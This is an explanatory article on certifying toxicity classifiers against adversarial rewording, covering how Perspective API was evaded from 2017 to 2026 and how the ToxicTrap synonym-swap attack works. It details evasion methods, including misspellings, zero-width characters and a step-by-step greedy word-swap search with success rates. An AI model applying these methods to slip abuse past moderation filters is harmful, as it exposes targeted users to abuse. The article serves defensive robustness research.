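# Certified Robustness of Toxicity Classifiers Against Adversarial Rewording

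## Toxicity classifiers, rewording attacks and what a certificate states

A toxicity classifier is a machine learning model that scores a text for abusiveness and flags it when the score passes a threshold. News sites, forums and social networks run these models because their users post far more than moderators can read. Some users respond by rewording an abusive comment until it scores as harmless, though anyone who reads it still recognises the abuse. One possible defence is a robustness certificate, a mathematical proof that no rewording within a stated set changes the classifier's verdict on a given text. Researchers first built such proofs for image classifiers and extended them to word swaps in 2019.

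Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Perspective is a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for outside publishers. It also gives separate scores for attributes such as insult, profanity and threat. Its last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but its design is well documented and typical of toxicity classifiers.

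### From a comment to a flag

A neural network computes with numbers, so a classifier first turns the comment into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words or pieces of text. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that looks up 512 numbers for each byte of the comment, which in English is roughly one letter. The model then forms candidate blocks of one to four neighbouring bytes, scores them and blends them in a weighted sum, so it learns its own word fragments and needs no fixed vocabulary. The fragments pass through 24 layers of a transformer, the type of network that also underlies large language models. These layers combine information from different positions in the comment. A final step reduces the result to a single number between 0 and 1, which Jigsaw treats as the probability that the comment is toxic.

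The classifier f labels a comment x as toxic if the comment's score s(x) is greater than the threshold t, and as harmless otherwise. This label is written f(x).

The platform chooses the threshold t and what happens when a comment is flagged. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes comment software with a default threshold of 0.8. A commenter who scores higher gets a warning and a chance to edit. If the edited version scores below 0.8, it appears on the site; otherwise it goes into a queue for a moderator to decide. Discourse's forum software scores every new post and can automatically flag those above a threshold. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system that deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to human reviewers. Most of Meta's removals are automatic, according to its *How technology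 detects violations*.

These arrangements differ a lot in how they treat flagged comments, but they all treat unflagged ones in much the same way. The comment is posted, and no moderator looks at it unless another user complains, which gives people who write toxic comments a reason to evade the classifier.

Platforms also change their thresholds. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, quotes Mark Zuckerberg's January 2025 announcement that Meta would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content." A higher threshold means fewer harmless posts are removed, but it also means an evader doesn't have to lower a comment's score as much. For example, a comment that scores 0.86 needs rewording to stay up when the threshold is 0.8, but not when it is 0.9.

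### Ways to reword, and what the attacker knows

Adversarial rewording means changing the words of a toxic text so that readers still find it toxic but the classifier does not flag it. Researchers usually sort these attacks by the size of the unit that changes. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) distinguishes changes to characters, words and whole sentences.

Character-level attacks misspell words or insert punctuation. They hurt classifiers with a fixed vocabulary, because the misspelt insult is not in that vocabulary, and this was one of Jigsaw's reasons for working with bytes. Spelling correction undoes many of these attacks. It does not undo a synonym swap, such as "fool" for "idiot", which leaves the text grammatical and correctly spelt. Word swaps have drawn the most research for that reason, including ToxicTrap, a synonym-swap attack on toxicity classifiers. Adding or deleting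 words changes the length of the comment, and a proof that considers alternatives for each position in a 20-word comment does not cover a version with 21 words. A full paraphrase is meant to keep the message but may share almost no words with the original. Bouri and colleagues object that paraphrases often alter the meaning, so the result may no longer be the same insult.

Real users mix these methods and add some that fit none of the categories. Help Net Security's *Roblox chat moderation gets bypassed by leet speak and code words* (2026) reports an audit in which researchers from two Arizona universities collected about two million chat messages from the gaming platform Roblox. Users respelled words, invented code words, and split phrases across several messages, each harmless when scored alone. A certificate for a single message gives no guarantee against phrases split this way.

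Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which word contributes most to the score and start there. Other attackers see only the scores and learn from each query whether the last change helped. Some learn only whether the comment was published, but even that can be useful. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) describes attackers who query a hidden model repeatedly, train a substitute on its answers and then attack the substitute. The Roblox users worked without a substitute model. The researchers followed 94 people whose messages the filter had blocked before, and found them trying one variant after another until one passed. Coral's polite warning may help honest commenters, but dishonest ones also learn from it that their current wording will not pass.

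A certificate covers every text in its set, whether an attacker finds that text by using gradients, by trying many rewordings or by chance.

### The formal statement

Take a comment x made of the words w₁, …, w_L. Each word wᵢ has a synonym set S(wᵢ), the list of words that may replace it, which contains wᵢ itself and which someone has fixed in advance. The perturbation set P(x) consists of all the texts that result from choosing one entry of S(wᵢ) at every position i. A certificate for x is a proof that

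for every x′ in P(x): f(x′) = f(x).

Research papers usually set a slightly stronger condition. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) and *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) both require that the constant verdict also match the true label. Without this requirement, a classifier that wrongly scores an abusive comment as harmless can still receive a valid certificate that it will make the same mistake under every listed swap.

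Much depends on how the lists of substitutes are built. Jia and colleagues allow at most eight substitutes per word. They take the word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space that other researchers had adjusted to push antonyms apart, then discard swaps to which a language model assigns too low a probability in the sentence. Ye and colleagues accept any word whose embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the original's. Both define substitutes relative to the original word, so an attacker cannot swap in a substitute and then replace it with a word from the substitute's own list.

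Treating all synonyms as one word would stop synonym swaps from affecting a classifier, with no proof needed, but the classifier could no longer recognize opinions or insults. Synonyms have synonyms of their own, so the groups merge. When Jia and colleagues grouped words this way, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary fell into a single group, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

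The perturbation set can also limit how many words change. Ye and colleagues call this limit R. The certified radius is the largest R for which the verdict provably stays the same. When R equals the length of the text, the attacker may replace every word.

### The half of the guarantee that moderation needs

The formula above treats the two verdicts alike. Evasion does not: the person posting an insult wants one particular error. Goyal and colleagues call an attack targeted when it aims at a specific wrong class, and here the target is always "harmless". So a moderation system mainly needs the one-sided form of the guarantee, in which a toxic comment stays flagged:

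for every x′ in P(x): s(x′) > t, where x is toxic.

In other words, the lowest score anywhere in the perturbation set must still be above the threshold. With only two verdicts, this is the general certificate restricted to toxic comments that the classifier flags before any rewording. With more than two, it is a weaker requirement. For example, if a classifier sorts comments into insults, threats and harmless remarks, rewording may change a comment's verdict from "insult" to "threat". That breaks the general certificate, but the comment is still flagged.

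The score version also has a practical advantage, because one proof covers a range of thresholds. If a method proves that no listed rewording of a comment scores below 0.83, the proof applies to any threshold under 0.83, such as 0.8, but not to 0.9. A platform that raises its threshold therefore loses some of its guarantees even though the network has not changed.

However, a classifier that flags every text trivially satisfies the one-sided guarantee. The guarantee is therefore informative only when reported with the rate at which the classifier flags harmless texts.

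### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Suppose a comment has 20 words and each word has 8 substitutes. Counting the original, there are 9 choices at each position, so the perturbation set contains 9²⁰ texts, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. A computer that classified a million of them per second would take about 385,000 years to get through them all. Longer texts have far more versions. The film reviews in Jia and colleagues' experiments had a median of 10³¹ and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

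Brute force is practical only for very small radii, where the number of swaps is tightly limited. If the attacker may replace at most three of the 20 words, there are 596,001 versions, and a platform could score them all. At five words there are about 528 million, which would be slow to score for one comment and impractical for a busy site.

Random sampling does not fill the gap. A billion samples would cover less than one ten-billionth of the full set, and an attacker looks for the rare version that works rather than choosing at random. Tests with a simulated attacker are also inconclusive, because if the search finds nothing, either no evading version exists or the search was too weak to find it. Ordinary test results can be very misleading. Ye and colleagues report that BERT, a widely used language network, classified 91% of unaltered film reviews correctly but only 20.1% under one word-swap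 attack. A stronger attack might lower that figure further.

### Three measures that are easy to confuse

Suppose a classifier flags 900 of 1,000 abusive comments, and an attack rewords 600 of those 900 so that they pass as harmless. The attack success rate is the share of correctly flagged texts that the attack defeats, here 600 out of 900, or 67%. Accuracy under this attack is the share of all texts that the classifier still gets right, here 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. A certification method then produces proofs for 200 of the same 1,000 comments. Certified accuracy is the share of all texts that are both correctly classified and certified, here 200 out of 1,000, or 20%.

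If the attack and the certificates use the same perturbation sets, the accuracy against a perfect attacker must lie between 20% and 30%. The attack found rewordings that fool the classifier for 600 comments, and the proofs show that no allowed rewording can do so for another 200. For the remaining 100, it is unknown whether such a rewording exists.

The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can be narrow or very wide. Jia and colleagues trained one type of network in different ways and measured both accuracies on 1,000 film reviews. After training on extra examples with randomly swapped words, the network had 35.2% accuracy under attack but only 0.3% certified accuracy, so its true worst-case accuracy could be almost anywhere between the two. After training designed to make proofs succeed, the figures were 75.0% and 74.2%, which leaves only 0.8 percentage points of uncertainty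 about its worst-case accuracy when words are swapped for the listed synonyms.

Two papers may report different attack success rates for the same events because they use different denominators. Goyal and colleagues, for example, divide by the total number of adversarial samples generated. Reported accuracy also depends on the share of toxic comments in the test set. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), switching off selected attention heads (components of a transformer that relate words to one another) as a defence lowered one toxicity classifier's accuracy on unaltered text by 1.67 percentage points when 10% of the comments were toxic, and by 36.88 points when 90% were. Overall accuracy can therefore hide a large drop in accuracy on toxic comments. Certified accuracy on toxic comments alone, reported with the rate of false flags, is more informative for a platform.

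### Sound but incomplete

A method can fail to certify a comment that no attack can break because no practical method checks every rewording in the perturbation set. Jia and colleagues replace the set of possible outcomes with a larger one that is easier to calculate with and certain to contain every real outcome. If even the worst point in the larger set leaves the verdict unchanged, the verdict holds for every real rewording. But the worst point may not correspond to any text, so it can change the verdict when no real rewording would.

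If the threshold is 0.8 and the lowest score any listed rewording can reach is 0.84, no listed rewording evades the classifier. A method that calculates with the larger set may still arrive at a lower bound of 0.76, which is too low for a certificate. Such a method is sound but incomplete, meaning that its certificates always hold but it fails to certify some robust cases. (Certificates from randomized smoothing, which rest on votes over sampled copies of a text, have a small stated chance of error.) A missing certificate is therefore not evidence that a comment is vulnerable, and a low certified accuracy may reflect a fragile classifier, an imprecise proof method, or both.

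### What a certificate depends on

Every certificate applies to one fixed model. The f in the formula includes the weights, the threshold and any clean-up of the text before scoring, and changing any of these requires a new proof. Platforms change them often. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes deployed models that staff monitor continuously and can quickly adjust. Platforms are also moving away from the kinds of models studied in the certification papers. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* (2026) reports that platforms now use large language models for labelling, detection, review and auditing, where they once relied on smaller networks such as BERT. Some of the newer classifiers take the moderation policy as part of their input, so editing the policy also changes f and requires a new proof.

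The certificate also covers only a fixed set of perturbations, and this is its weakest point. Bouri and colleagues point out that many certified defences assume access to the attacker's synonym set, which they call "often unrealistic in practice." A newly coined insult will not be on any list of synonyms, so the certificate does not cover it. One also cannot compare certified accuracies across papers without first comparing the lists, because a shorter list makes the proof easier and the certified accuracy higher.

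Each certificate applies to one text, so a new comment needs its own, even if the classifier has a certified accuracy of 74% on a test set. Computing certificates can be fast. Jia and colleagues computed them for 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds, while their simulated attack on the same reviews took more than three hours.

A platform, however, receives only the text after any rewording. Suppose it scores a comment x′ as harmless and certifies that verdict. If synonymy is symmetric, as Ye and colleagues assume, then the perturbation set of x′ contains every original x that the author could have turned into x′ by listed swaps. The certificate proves that any such x would also have scored as harmless, so the swaps did not help the author evade the classifier. The comment may still be abusive, but the classifier would have missed it without the swaps too. A harmless verdict without a certificate leaves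 evasion possible, and because the certification methods are incomplete, many innocent comments will also lack certificates.

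## How the Perspective API was evaded, 2017 to 2026

Jigsaw released Perspective in early 2017, and researchers had fooled it by the end of February. Over the next nine years, Jigsaw retrained and then rebuilt the model, outsiders proposed add-on defences, and new attacks kept appearing. The record is long partly because Jigsaw published papers, training data and its own bias tests. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that a long record doesn't make Perspective worse than commercial rivals that nobody could inspect.

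### Who relied on the scores

Google and Jigsaw trained the first version of Perspective on millions of comments from publishers, which panels of ten people rated from "very toxic" to "very healthy". By February 2021 the service was handling 500 million requests a day, according to a Jigsaw press release (2021). The New York Times used the scores to choose which comments its moderators read first and to approve those most likely to pass. FACEIT, a European gaming platform, used them to issue warnings and bans, which players could appeal to a human moderator.

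Other customers showed commenters Perspective's rating before they posted. In a controlled study with the newspaper group McClatchy, 40% of users changed their comment in response. Among people who edited their language on OpenWeb, which runs comment sections for publishers, 44.7% replaced or removed offensive words and 7.6% rewrote the whole comment. Jigsaw presented these figures as a success, and many of the edits were probably sincere. But its release omits what nearly half of the OpenWeb group changed, and it does not separate people who softened an insult from people who disguised it.

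Researchers depended on Perspective too. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter the models' training text.

### The first attack

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine abusive sentences from Perspective's demonstration page and made small changes to the offending words, such as adding a full stop or doubling a letter. They could see only the scores, not the model or its training data. The original sentences scored between 79% and 91%, and the altered ones between 2% and 20%. One comment about climate change, which ended by calling the reader an idiot, dropped from 84% to 20% when the team doubled one letter.

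Nine hand-picked sentences can't show how often such an attack would succeed on real comments. The team also found Perspective somewhat robust to random misspellings, so an attacker had to look for a change that worked. But the team had not searched for the most damaging change, and a change that worked on a word in one sentence tended to work on the same word in others. An attacker could therefore compile a dictionary of these changes and reuse it. This weakens one of the defences the paper suggests, temporarily blocking users who fail the filter several times, because a user with somebody else's dictionary may not need several tries.

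The same paper reports the opposite error, in which negated insults still received high toxicity scores. "It's stupid and wrong" scored 89%, and "It's not stupid and wrong" scored 83%. All nine negated sentences scored between 65% and 84%, and four of them would have exceeded a threshold of 80%, the default in Coral's comment software. Perspective seems to have reacted strongly to familiar insults and only weakly to negation.

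Misspelling and negation expose different kinds of fault for certification. A certificate proves that a classifier's verdict stays the same when the text is changed in specified ways. This is the right test for misspellings, because a misspelt insult is still an insult. But adding "not" can turn an insult into a harmless remark, so the verdict should change. A classifier that ignored the word "not" would pass any certificate that covered inserting it. Such certificates therefore cannot expose the negation fault, and a sensible perturbation set would leave negation out.

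### Repairs and the next attack

Jigsaw welcomed the study. Its product manager, CJ Adams, conceded that Perspective would "only detect patterns that are similar to examples of toxicity it has seen before" (Engadget, *Typos are kryptonite to Alphabet's anti-trolling API*, 2017). He invited users to submit corrections for training. Pete Burnap, a computer scientist at Cardiff University, told the BBC in *Google's troll-hunting AI fooled by typos* that Jigsaw would probably add adversarial examples to its training set. Hosseini and colleagues doubted that anyone could train a model on every variant of every word.

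Perspective had improved by 2018, when Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues applied the published alterations to the same nine sentences in *All You Need is "Love"* and got much higher toxicity scores than the 2017 team had. They then changed the spacing and added one friendly word instead, and all nine sentences scored below 0.40, the level under which Perspective labelled a comment unlikely to be toxic.

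After Jigsaw's update, the published disguises no longer worked well, but Jigsaw could not have claimed that the nine sentences were safe from other disguises. Testing after a repair establishes that s(x′) > t only for the altered texts x′ that the operator tested. An evader needs just one readable, untested version that scores t or less, and the tested texts are a tiny fraction of the possible alterations. Adding Gröndahl's versions to the tests would have dealt with those versions but left most others untested. A certificate would also cover the untested texts in its set, but one for synonym swaps would not have covered the attacks of 2017 or 2018, since neither used synonyms.

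### A filter in front of the model

Outsiders also tried to defend Perspective without changing it. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, put a filter in front of the service to find disguised forms of listed insults in each comment and restore the plain spelling. They took 24 toxic comments from the demonstration page and generated 1,000 disguised variants of each at two settings, one altering about half the letters in the offending terms and the other nearly all of them.

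Without the filter, the average score fell below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments at the lighter setting and for 22 at the heavier one. With the filter, the average returned to within 0.03 of the original score for 21 comments at the lighter setting and 20 at the heavier one, and the largest remaining gap was 0.26. The filter roughly doubled processing time.

These results are good, but the test favored the filter. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano drew up the list of insults from the same 24 comments they tested on and generated the disguises with the substitution scheme the filter was designed to reverse. The experiment therefore shows that the filter can undo the kind of disguise it was built for when the insult is already on its list. They left swapped letters for future work, although Hosseini and colleagues had used a swap in 2017.

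A second filter deleted listed negated insults, which brought the scores of most of the harmless negated sentences below 0.5. Some of the others still scored higher because Jigsaw had retrained Perspective during the study, and the newer model had begun to react to words that were not on the list, such as "dishonest" and "short-sighted".

### Rebuilding the model

The byte-level model that Jigsaw introduced in 2022 was a more thorough repair because it had no fixed vocabulary that misspellings could evade. Lees and colleagues report that it matched or beat strong baselines on deliberately obscured comments, but they describe work on resisting such attacks as "ongoing". The benchmark results cover only the examples tested. Before the rebuild, *Fall of Giants* (2021) had tested Perspective against the insertion of invisible zero-width characters. The median score on hateful sentences fell only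 from 0.95 to about 0.84, though the paper adds that one such character per negative word seemed enough to damage the model's confidence. Researchers have since tested Perspective on perturbed hate speech written by language models.

### Negation again

Nine years after the first attack, Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) returned to negation in *Not-in-Perspective*. They inserted "not" before the offensive words in comments from two of Jigsaw's test sets, producing 382 and 418 sentences, and counted all the new sentences as harmless. Perspective's accuracy was 0.003 on each set, meaning it classified about one sentence correctly in each.

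Their remedy was a program wrapped around the classifier. It splits a comment into segments according to what "not" applies to and gets a score sᵢ for each. If a negated segment scores above 0.5, the program replaces sᵢ with 1 − sᵢ. It then averages the results, weighting each segment by its share of the words. This version had accuracies of 0.82 and 0.87 on the two sets. Another version, which estimates the weights from extra queries to Perspective, reached 0.84 and 0.86.

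The improvement is large, but there are several reasons to be careful with it:

- Every sentence in the test counts as harmless, so a program that never flagged anything would score a perfect 1.0.
- Some of the sentences contained further insults that the procedure had not negated. Perspective may have been right to flag those.
- Much of the effect can come from the averaging. On the climate comment, now ending "you are not an idiot", the wrapper lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.107, but averaging without any reversal already lowered it to 0.198. The same arithmetic could dilute a real insult in a long comment that happens to contain a "not".

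Alexiou and Mertoguno do not say when they did their scoring. They last accessed several of the web pages they cite in April 2022, so the figures may describe a much older version of Perspective than the one running in 2026.

### Updates without version numbers

That uncertainty would matter less if Perspective's scores had carried a version number. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained the model without changelogs and gave users no way to stay on a fixed version. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but warned that it could not announce them all.

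*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured how Perspective's scores had changed over time. It took about 100,000 passages of web text that other researchers had scored before September 2020 and rescored them in February 2023. The number of passages scoring 0.75 or above fell from about 25,000 to 5,228. The passages' openings were also scored separately, and the number above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although 232 openings went from harmless to toxic.

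The texts were identical, so the model must have changed. A platform that had kept its threshold at 0.75 throughout would have flagged about four-fifths fewer of these passages in 2023. Scores could also change quickly. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of one method for making language models less toxic, published only months earlier, its toxicity figure dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. They found no announcement that explained the drop.

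Jigsaw had good reason to keep retraining, because slurs and coded language change. But users could not tell which model had produced a given score.

### What an update does to a certificate

If Jigsaw had issued robustness certificates for Perspective, each would have been a proof about s_θ, the scorer with learned weights θ. Retraining replaces θ with new weights θ′. The old proof would still be correct for the old model, but it would not apply to the scores users receive from the new one, so moderators could no longer rely on it.

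One could try to carry it over. Suppose the proof for a toxic comment x gave a lower bound of t + m, so that the comment had a margin of m above the threshold t. The flag would survive the update if someone could also prove that

for every x′ in P(x): s_θ′(x′) ≥ s_θ(x′) − δ, with δ < m.

This condition again covers the entire perturbation set, and proving it is probably no easier than certifying the new model directly. The margin may also be small. A comment with a certified minimum of 0.84 and a threshold of 0.8 has a margin of 0.04. In the comparison by Pozzobon and colleagues, the average score of the openings fell by 0.10. That average covers mostly harmless text and doesn't limit how much any one comment's score can change, but it suggests that updates can move scores by more than that margin.

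If the API were updated silently, a platform would not know when to ask for new certificates. It could rescore a fixed set of control texts every day, much as Pozzobon and colleagues recommend for benchmarks. A changed score would reveal an update, but the platform would miss any update that changed scores only for texts outside the control set.

Freezing the model would preserve the certificates, but it would be a bad choice if the frozen model missed every insult coined afterwards. The operator would do better to number each version and recompute the certificates whenever the model changes.

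Outsiders would still have to take the operator's word for any robustness certificates. Methods that pass bounds through a network need its weights, which Jigsaw kept private. Randomized smoothing needs only a classifier's answers, but it certifies the majority vote over altered copies rather than the single score that Perspective returned, and the model must not change while those answers are collected. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit missing from its published documentation. A proof that assumed the model read the whole comment would therefore not have applied to the deployed system.

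Perspective API shuts down on December 31, 2026. According to its closure notice, demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and users will get no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets, but researchers can't use these to test new rewordings. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language. If Jigsaw released the weights as well, researchers could at least attempt proofs about a model that no longer changes.

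Some of the replacements have the same problem. Staff at Discourse now direct users of its Perspective plugin to tools based on large language models. OpenAI's moderation service runs under a single "latest" label, and Hartmann and colleagues note that the model behind it may change. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma have downloadable weights, so a platform can keep a fixed copy of either classifier. But both take the moderation policy from a written prompt, which would also have to stay fixed for a certificate to hold.

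## ToxicTrap, a synonym-swap attack on toxicity classifiers

The attacks on Perspective altered spelling, spacing and negation. In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2023), Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues at Amazon Web Services measured the effect of swapping words instead. Their program, ToxicTrap, alters a toxic comment a little at a time until a classifier scores it as harmless.

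The researchers tested ToxicTrap on three classifiers they had trained themselves. Two used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and were trained on Wikipedia discussion comments released by Jigsaw. One of these classified comments as toxic or harmless, and the other assigned separate labels such as insult, threat and obscenity. The third used BERT and classified tweets as harmless, offensive or hateful. All three are small by the standards of 2026, so the results apply to an older generation of moderation models.

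### How the attack works

ToxicTrap has four parts: a goal, a set of permitted changes, a search method and a set of constraints.

The goal is to remove the flag completely. For the classifier with several labels, this means that the harmless label must come on and every toxic label must go off:

s_harmless(x′) > 0.5, and s_k(x′) < 0.5 for every toxic label k.

A rewording succeeds only if it removes every toxic label, because a comment that loses "insult" but keeps "obscenity" would still be flagged. A successful attack is therefore a counterexample to the one-sided guarantee that moderation needs. To measure progress, the program adds the harmless score to the sum of 1 − s_k over the toxic labels, and keeps a change only if this total rises.

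ToxicTrap can take synonyms from three sources. The first is a word's 5, 20 or 50 nearest neighbours in an embedding space adjusted to separate antonyms, much like the one Jia and colleagues used for their lists. The second is WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The third is BERT, which predicts words that could fill the gap left by the original. ToxicTrap can also alter characters, for example by replacing a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet. The version that Bespalov and colleagues recommend combines 20 neighbours with character changes, so their headline figures reflect both synonym swaps and character changes.

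The search is greedy, meaning that it makes the best available change at each step and never goes back:

1. Replace each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word, and record how much the score moves towards harmless.
2. Rank the words by that movement.
3. Take the top word, try its permitted replacements and keep the most effective one.
4. Stop if the comment has lost its flag. Otherwise move to the next word, until the limit on changes is reached.

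This needs only the classifier's scores, which Perspective gave to anyone who asked.

The constraints are meant to keep the text readable and its meaning intact. ToxicTrap may change at most 10% of the words, and each replacement must be the same part of speech as the original. The new text must also have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the old one, based on the angle between their Universal Sentence Encoder embeddings. This means the angle can be at most about 29 degrees.

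In the paper's opening example, the classifier gave "The village idiot" a 92.83% toxicity score. ToxicTrap replaced "idiot" with a cruder insult, and the score fell to 0.066%. That swap changed a third of the text, so the 10% limit evidently did not apply strictly to short texts. In the tweet experiments, successful attacks changed about 19% of the words on average.

### How often it succeeded

With the recommended settings, ToxicTrap evaded the two Wikipedia classifiers almost every time, but it was less successful on tweets. The table gives Bespalov and colleagues' attack success rates for the greedy search, with matching parts of speech.

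| Permitted changes | Wikipedia, one verdict | Wikipedia, several labels | Tweets, three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nearest neighbours | 86.0% | 84.3% | 33.7% |
| WordNet synonyms | 89.6% | 87.7% | 56.7% |
| 20 guesses from BERT | 93.3% | 92.7% | 65.2% |
| 20 nearest neighbours | 96.8% | 95.9% | 66.7% |
| 50 nearest neighbours | 98.4% | 97.9% | 70.0% |
| 20 nearest neighbours plus character changes | 99.3% | 98.8% | 72.2% |

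Character changes added only a few points, so synonyms account for most of the attack's success. The length of the list mattered much more on tweets, where increasing it from 5 neighbours to 50 doubled the success rate. A certificate that covered only the five nearest neighbours would not have protected against the extra swaps.

The attacks also needed few queries. The recommended version averaged 48 or 49 per comment on each of the three classifiers. A person typing variants by hand might give up before then, but a script could send that many automatically.

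The success rate was lower for tweets partly because the greedy search failed on many tweets that were vulnerable to the attack. Beam search, which keeps several partly altered versions instead of one, raised the success rate on tweets from 72% to 90%, using 442 queries per tweet.

These rates count only comments that the classifier flagged before the attack. The one-verdict classifier flagged 59.76% of the 8,909 toxic Wikipedia comments in the test set, or about 5,324. When ToxicTrap could use 20 neighbours and no character changes, about 173 of these stayed flagged, which is 1.9% of all the toxic comments. If a perturbation set included those swaps, no method could certify more than 1.9% of the toxic comments for this classifier, because the attack had already found a counterexample for each of the other flagged comments.

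That ceiling holds even if some of the counterexamples are flawed, because a certificate has to cover every rewording in the set. It is relevant to real evasion only if the altered comments are still abusive.

### Whether the swaps keep the meaning

Some of the paper's examples are no longer abusive after the swap. In one tweet, the nearest-neighbour list replaced an insult with "moron", which is still an insult, but BERT replaced it with "child". In another, BERT replaced a slur with "wolf", and WordNet replaced it with "fatigue", a synonym for an unrelated meaning of the word. Bespalov and colleagues recommend the nearest-neighbour lists partly because they noticed that BERT's substitutes often weren't toxic.

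The attack success rate includes cases where the classifier doesn't flag a message that calls someone a child. Such a message may be rude, but leaving it unflagged is hardly an error.

Other researchers had already found this problem in attacks on general text classifiers. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found that the changes made by two synonym attacks often altered the meaning, and that 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors. They concluded that the attacks should require much higher minimum similarities. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that four common methods make bad swaps because WordNet synonyms ignore which sense of a word the sentence uses, and because filtering by embedding similarity does not reliably remove words that change the meaning.

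The lowest estimate of how many word swaps preserve meaning comes from Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*. They ran four word-swap attacks on BERT classifiers for news articles and Yelp reviews, then paid crowd workers to judge individual swaps. The workers saw each changed word with some surrounding text and rated from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the meaning. An average of 5, or "somewhat agree", counted as valid. Only 24% of swaps scored above 5 for TextFooler, the best-rated attack, and 3% did for the worst-rated.

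Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues required every swap to be valid. If q is the share of valid swaps and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, then

share of valid attacks ≈ Σ p(i) · qⁱ.

With q = 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, and one that changes three has a 1.4% chance. Averaged over the actual numbers of changes, the estimated share of valid attacks was about 4% for TextFooler and about 1% for the worst attack. The claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning comes from these estimates. The formula wrongly treats swaps as independent, but Hauser and colleagues argue that this probably makes their estimate of valid attacks too high.

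The figure does not apply directly to toxicity because toxic comments can be short, and a single swap may be enough, as in the "village idiot" example. More importantly, an evader doesn't need to preserve the exact meaning. Replacing "idiot" with a cruder word changes what the sentence says about the target but still insults them.

*TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the Amazon group, generated 936,742 altered comments with 25 versions of ToxicTrap and other attacks. Annotators judged a random sample of 200 and found 88.5% still toxic and 79.6% natural enough for a person to have written. One good example changed "imbecile" to "knucklehead", while a bad one changed "incompetent idiots" to "capable geeks".

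That is much better than 4%, but it doesn't measure synonym swaps alone. Many of the altered comments contained misspellings, which readers easily decode. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, had people rate comments with disguised spellings and added harmless phrases, and found no significant drop in perceived toxicity. A comment may also stay toxic because of words the attack didn't change. Still, if the 88.5% applied to ToxicTrap's result on the classifier with several labels, the success rate would still be about 87%, down from 98.8%.

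Suppose, though, that Hauser and colleagues' estimate did apply. An evader could easily spot bad rewordings, such as "wolf" in place of a stronger insult, discard them and keep trying. If each rewording that passed the classifier had an independent 4% chance of preserving the meaning, 17 of them would give an even chance of at least one good one. At 1%, it would take 69. These numbers are only illustrative, because in practice the attempts would not be independent and some comments may have no good rewording. But a low share of valid attacks mostly just slows the evader down.

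Hauser and colleagues' experiments suggest that some good rewordings still fool BERT under much stricter limits. They raised TextFooler's minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.8 and required each sentence to stay closer to the original text. The attack's success rate fell from 85% to 7.5% on news and from 90% to 11% on Yelp reviews. BERT was therefore far more robust than the original figures implied, but roughly one text in ten was still vulnerable, which is a lot for spam or abuse, where people can try as often as they like.

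Swaps that change the meaning matter more for certificates than for evaders. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, point out that an evader has no reason to make an edit that loses the message. But a certificate has to cover every swap on the list. If "child" is on the list for an insult, the original can be certified only if the classifier also flags the version with "child", even if that version is harmless. Shortening the list avoids this but leaves out real insults, and the tweet results show how many evasions a short list can miss.

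### Adversarial training

The obvious repair is to show the classifier the rewordings that fooled it. In adversarial training, developers attack their own training comments, keep the toxic label on each successful rewording x′ and train on both versions. The training minimises the average of

loss(x, y) + λ · loss(x′, y),

where y is the correct label, the loss measures how wrong the classifier is, and λ sets how much the altered text counts.

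Bespalov and colleagues tried two versions. The first used only rewordings from ToxicTrap. The second used five other attacks, adapted to the same goal, and held out ToxicTrap for testing.

On tweets, training the classifier on ToxicTrap's own rewordings cut the attack's success rate from 72% to 11%, and training it on the other five attacks cut the rate to 6%. The second result is impressive, but one of those five attacks drew its swaps from the same 20 nearest neighbours as ToxicTrap, and others used similar character changes. The experiment therefore shows that the defence carries over to a new combination of familiar changes.

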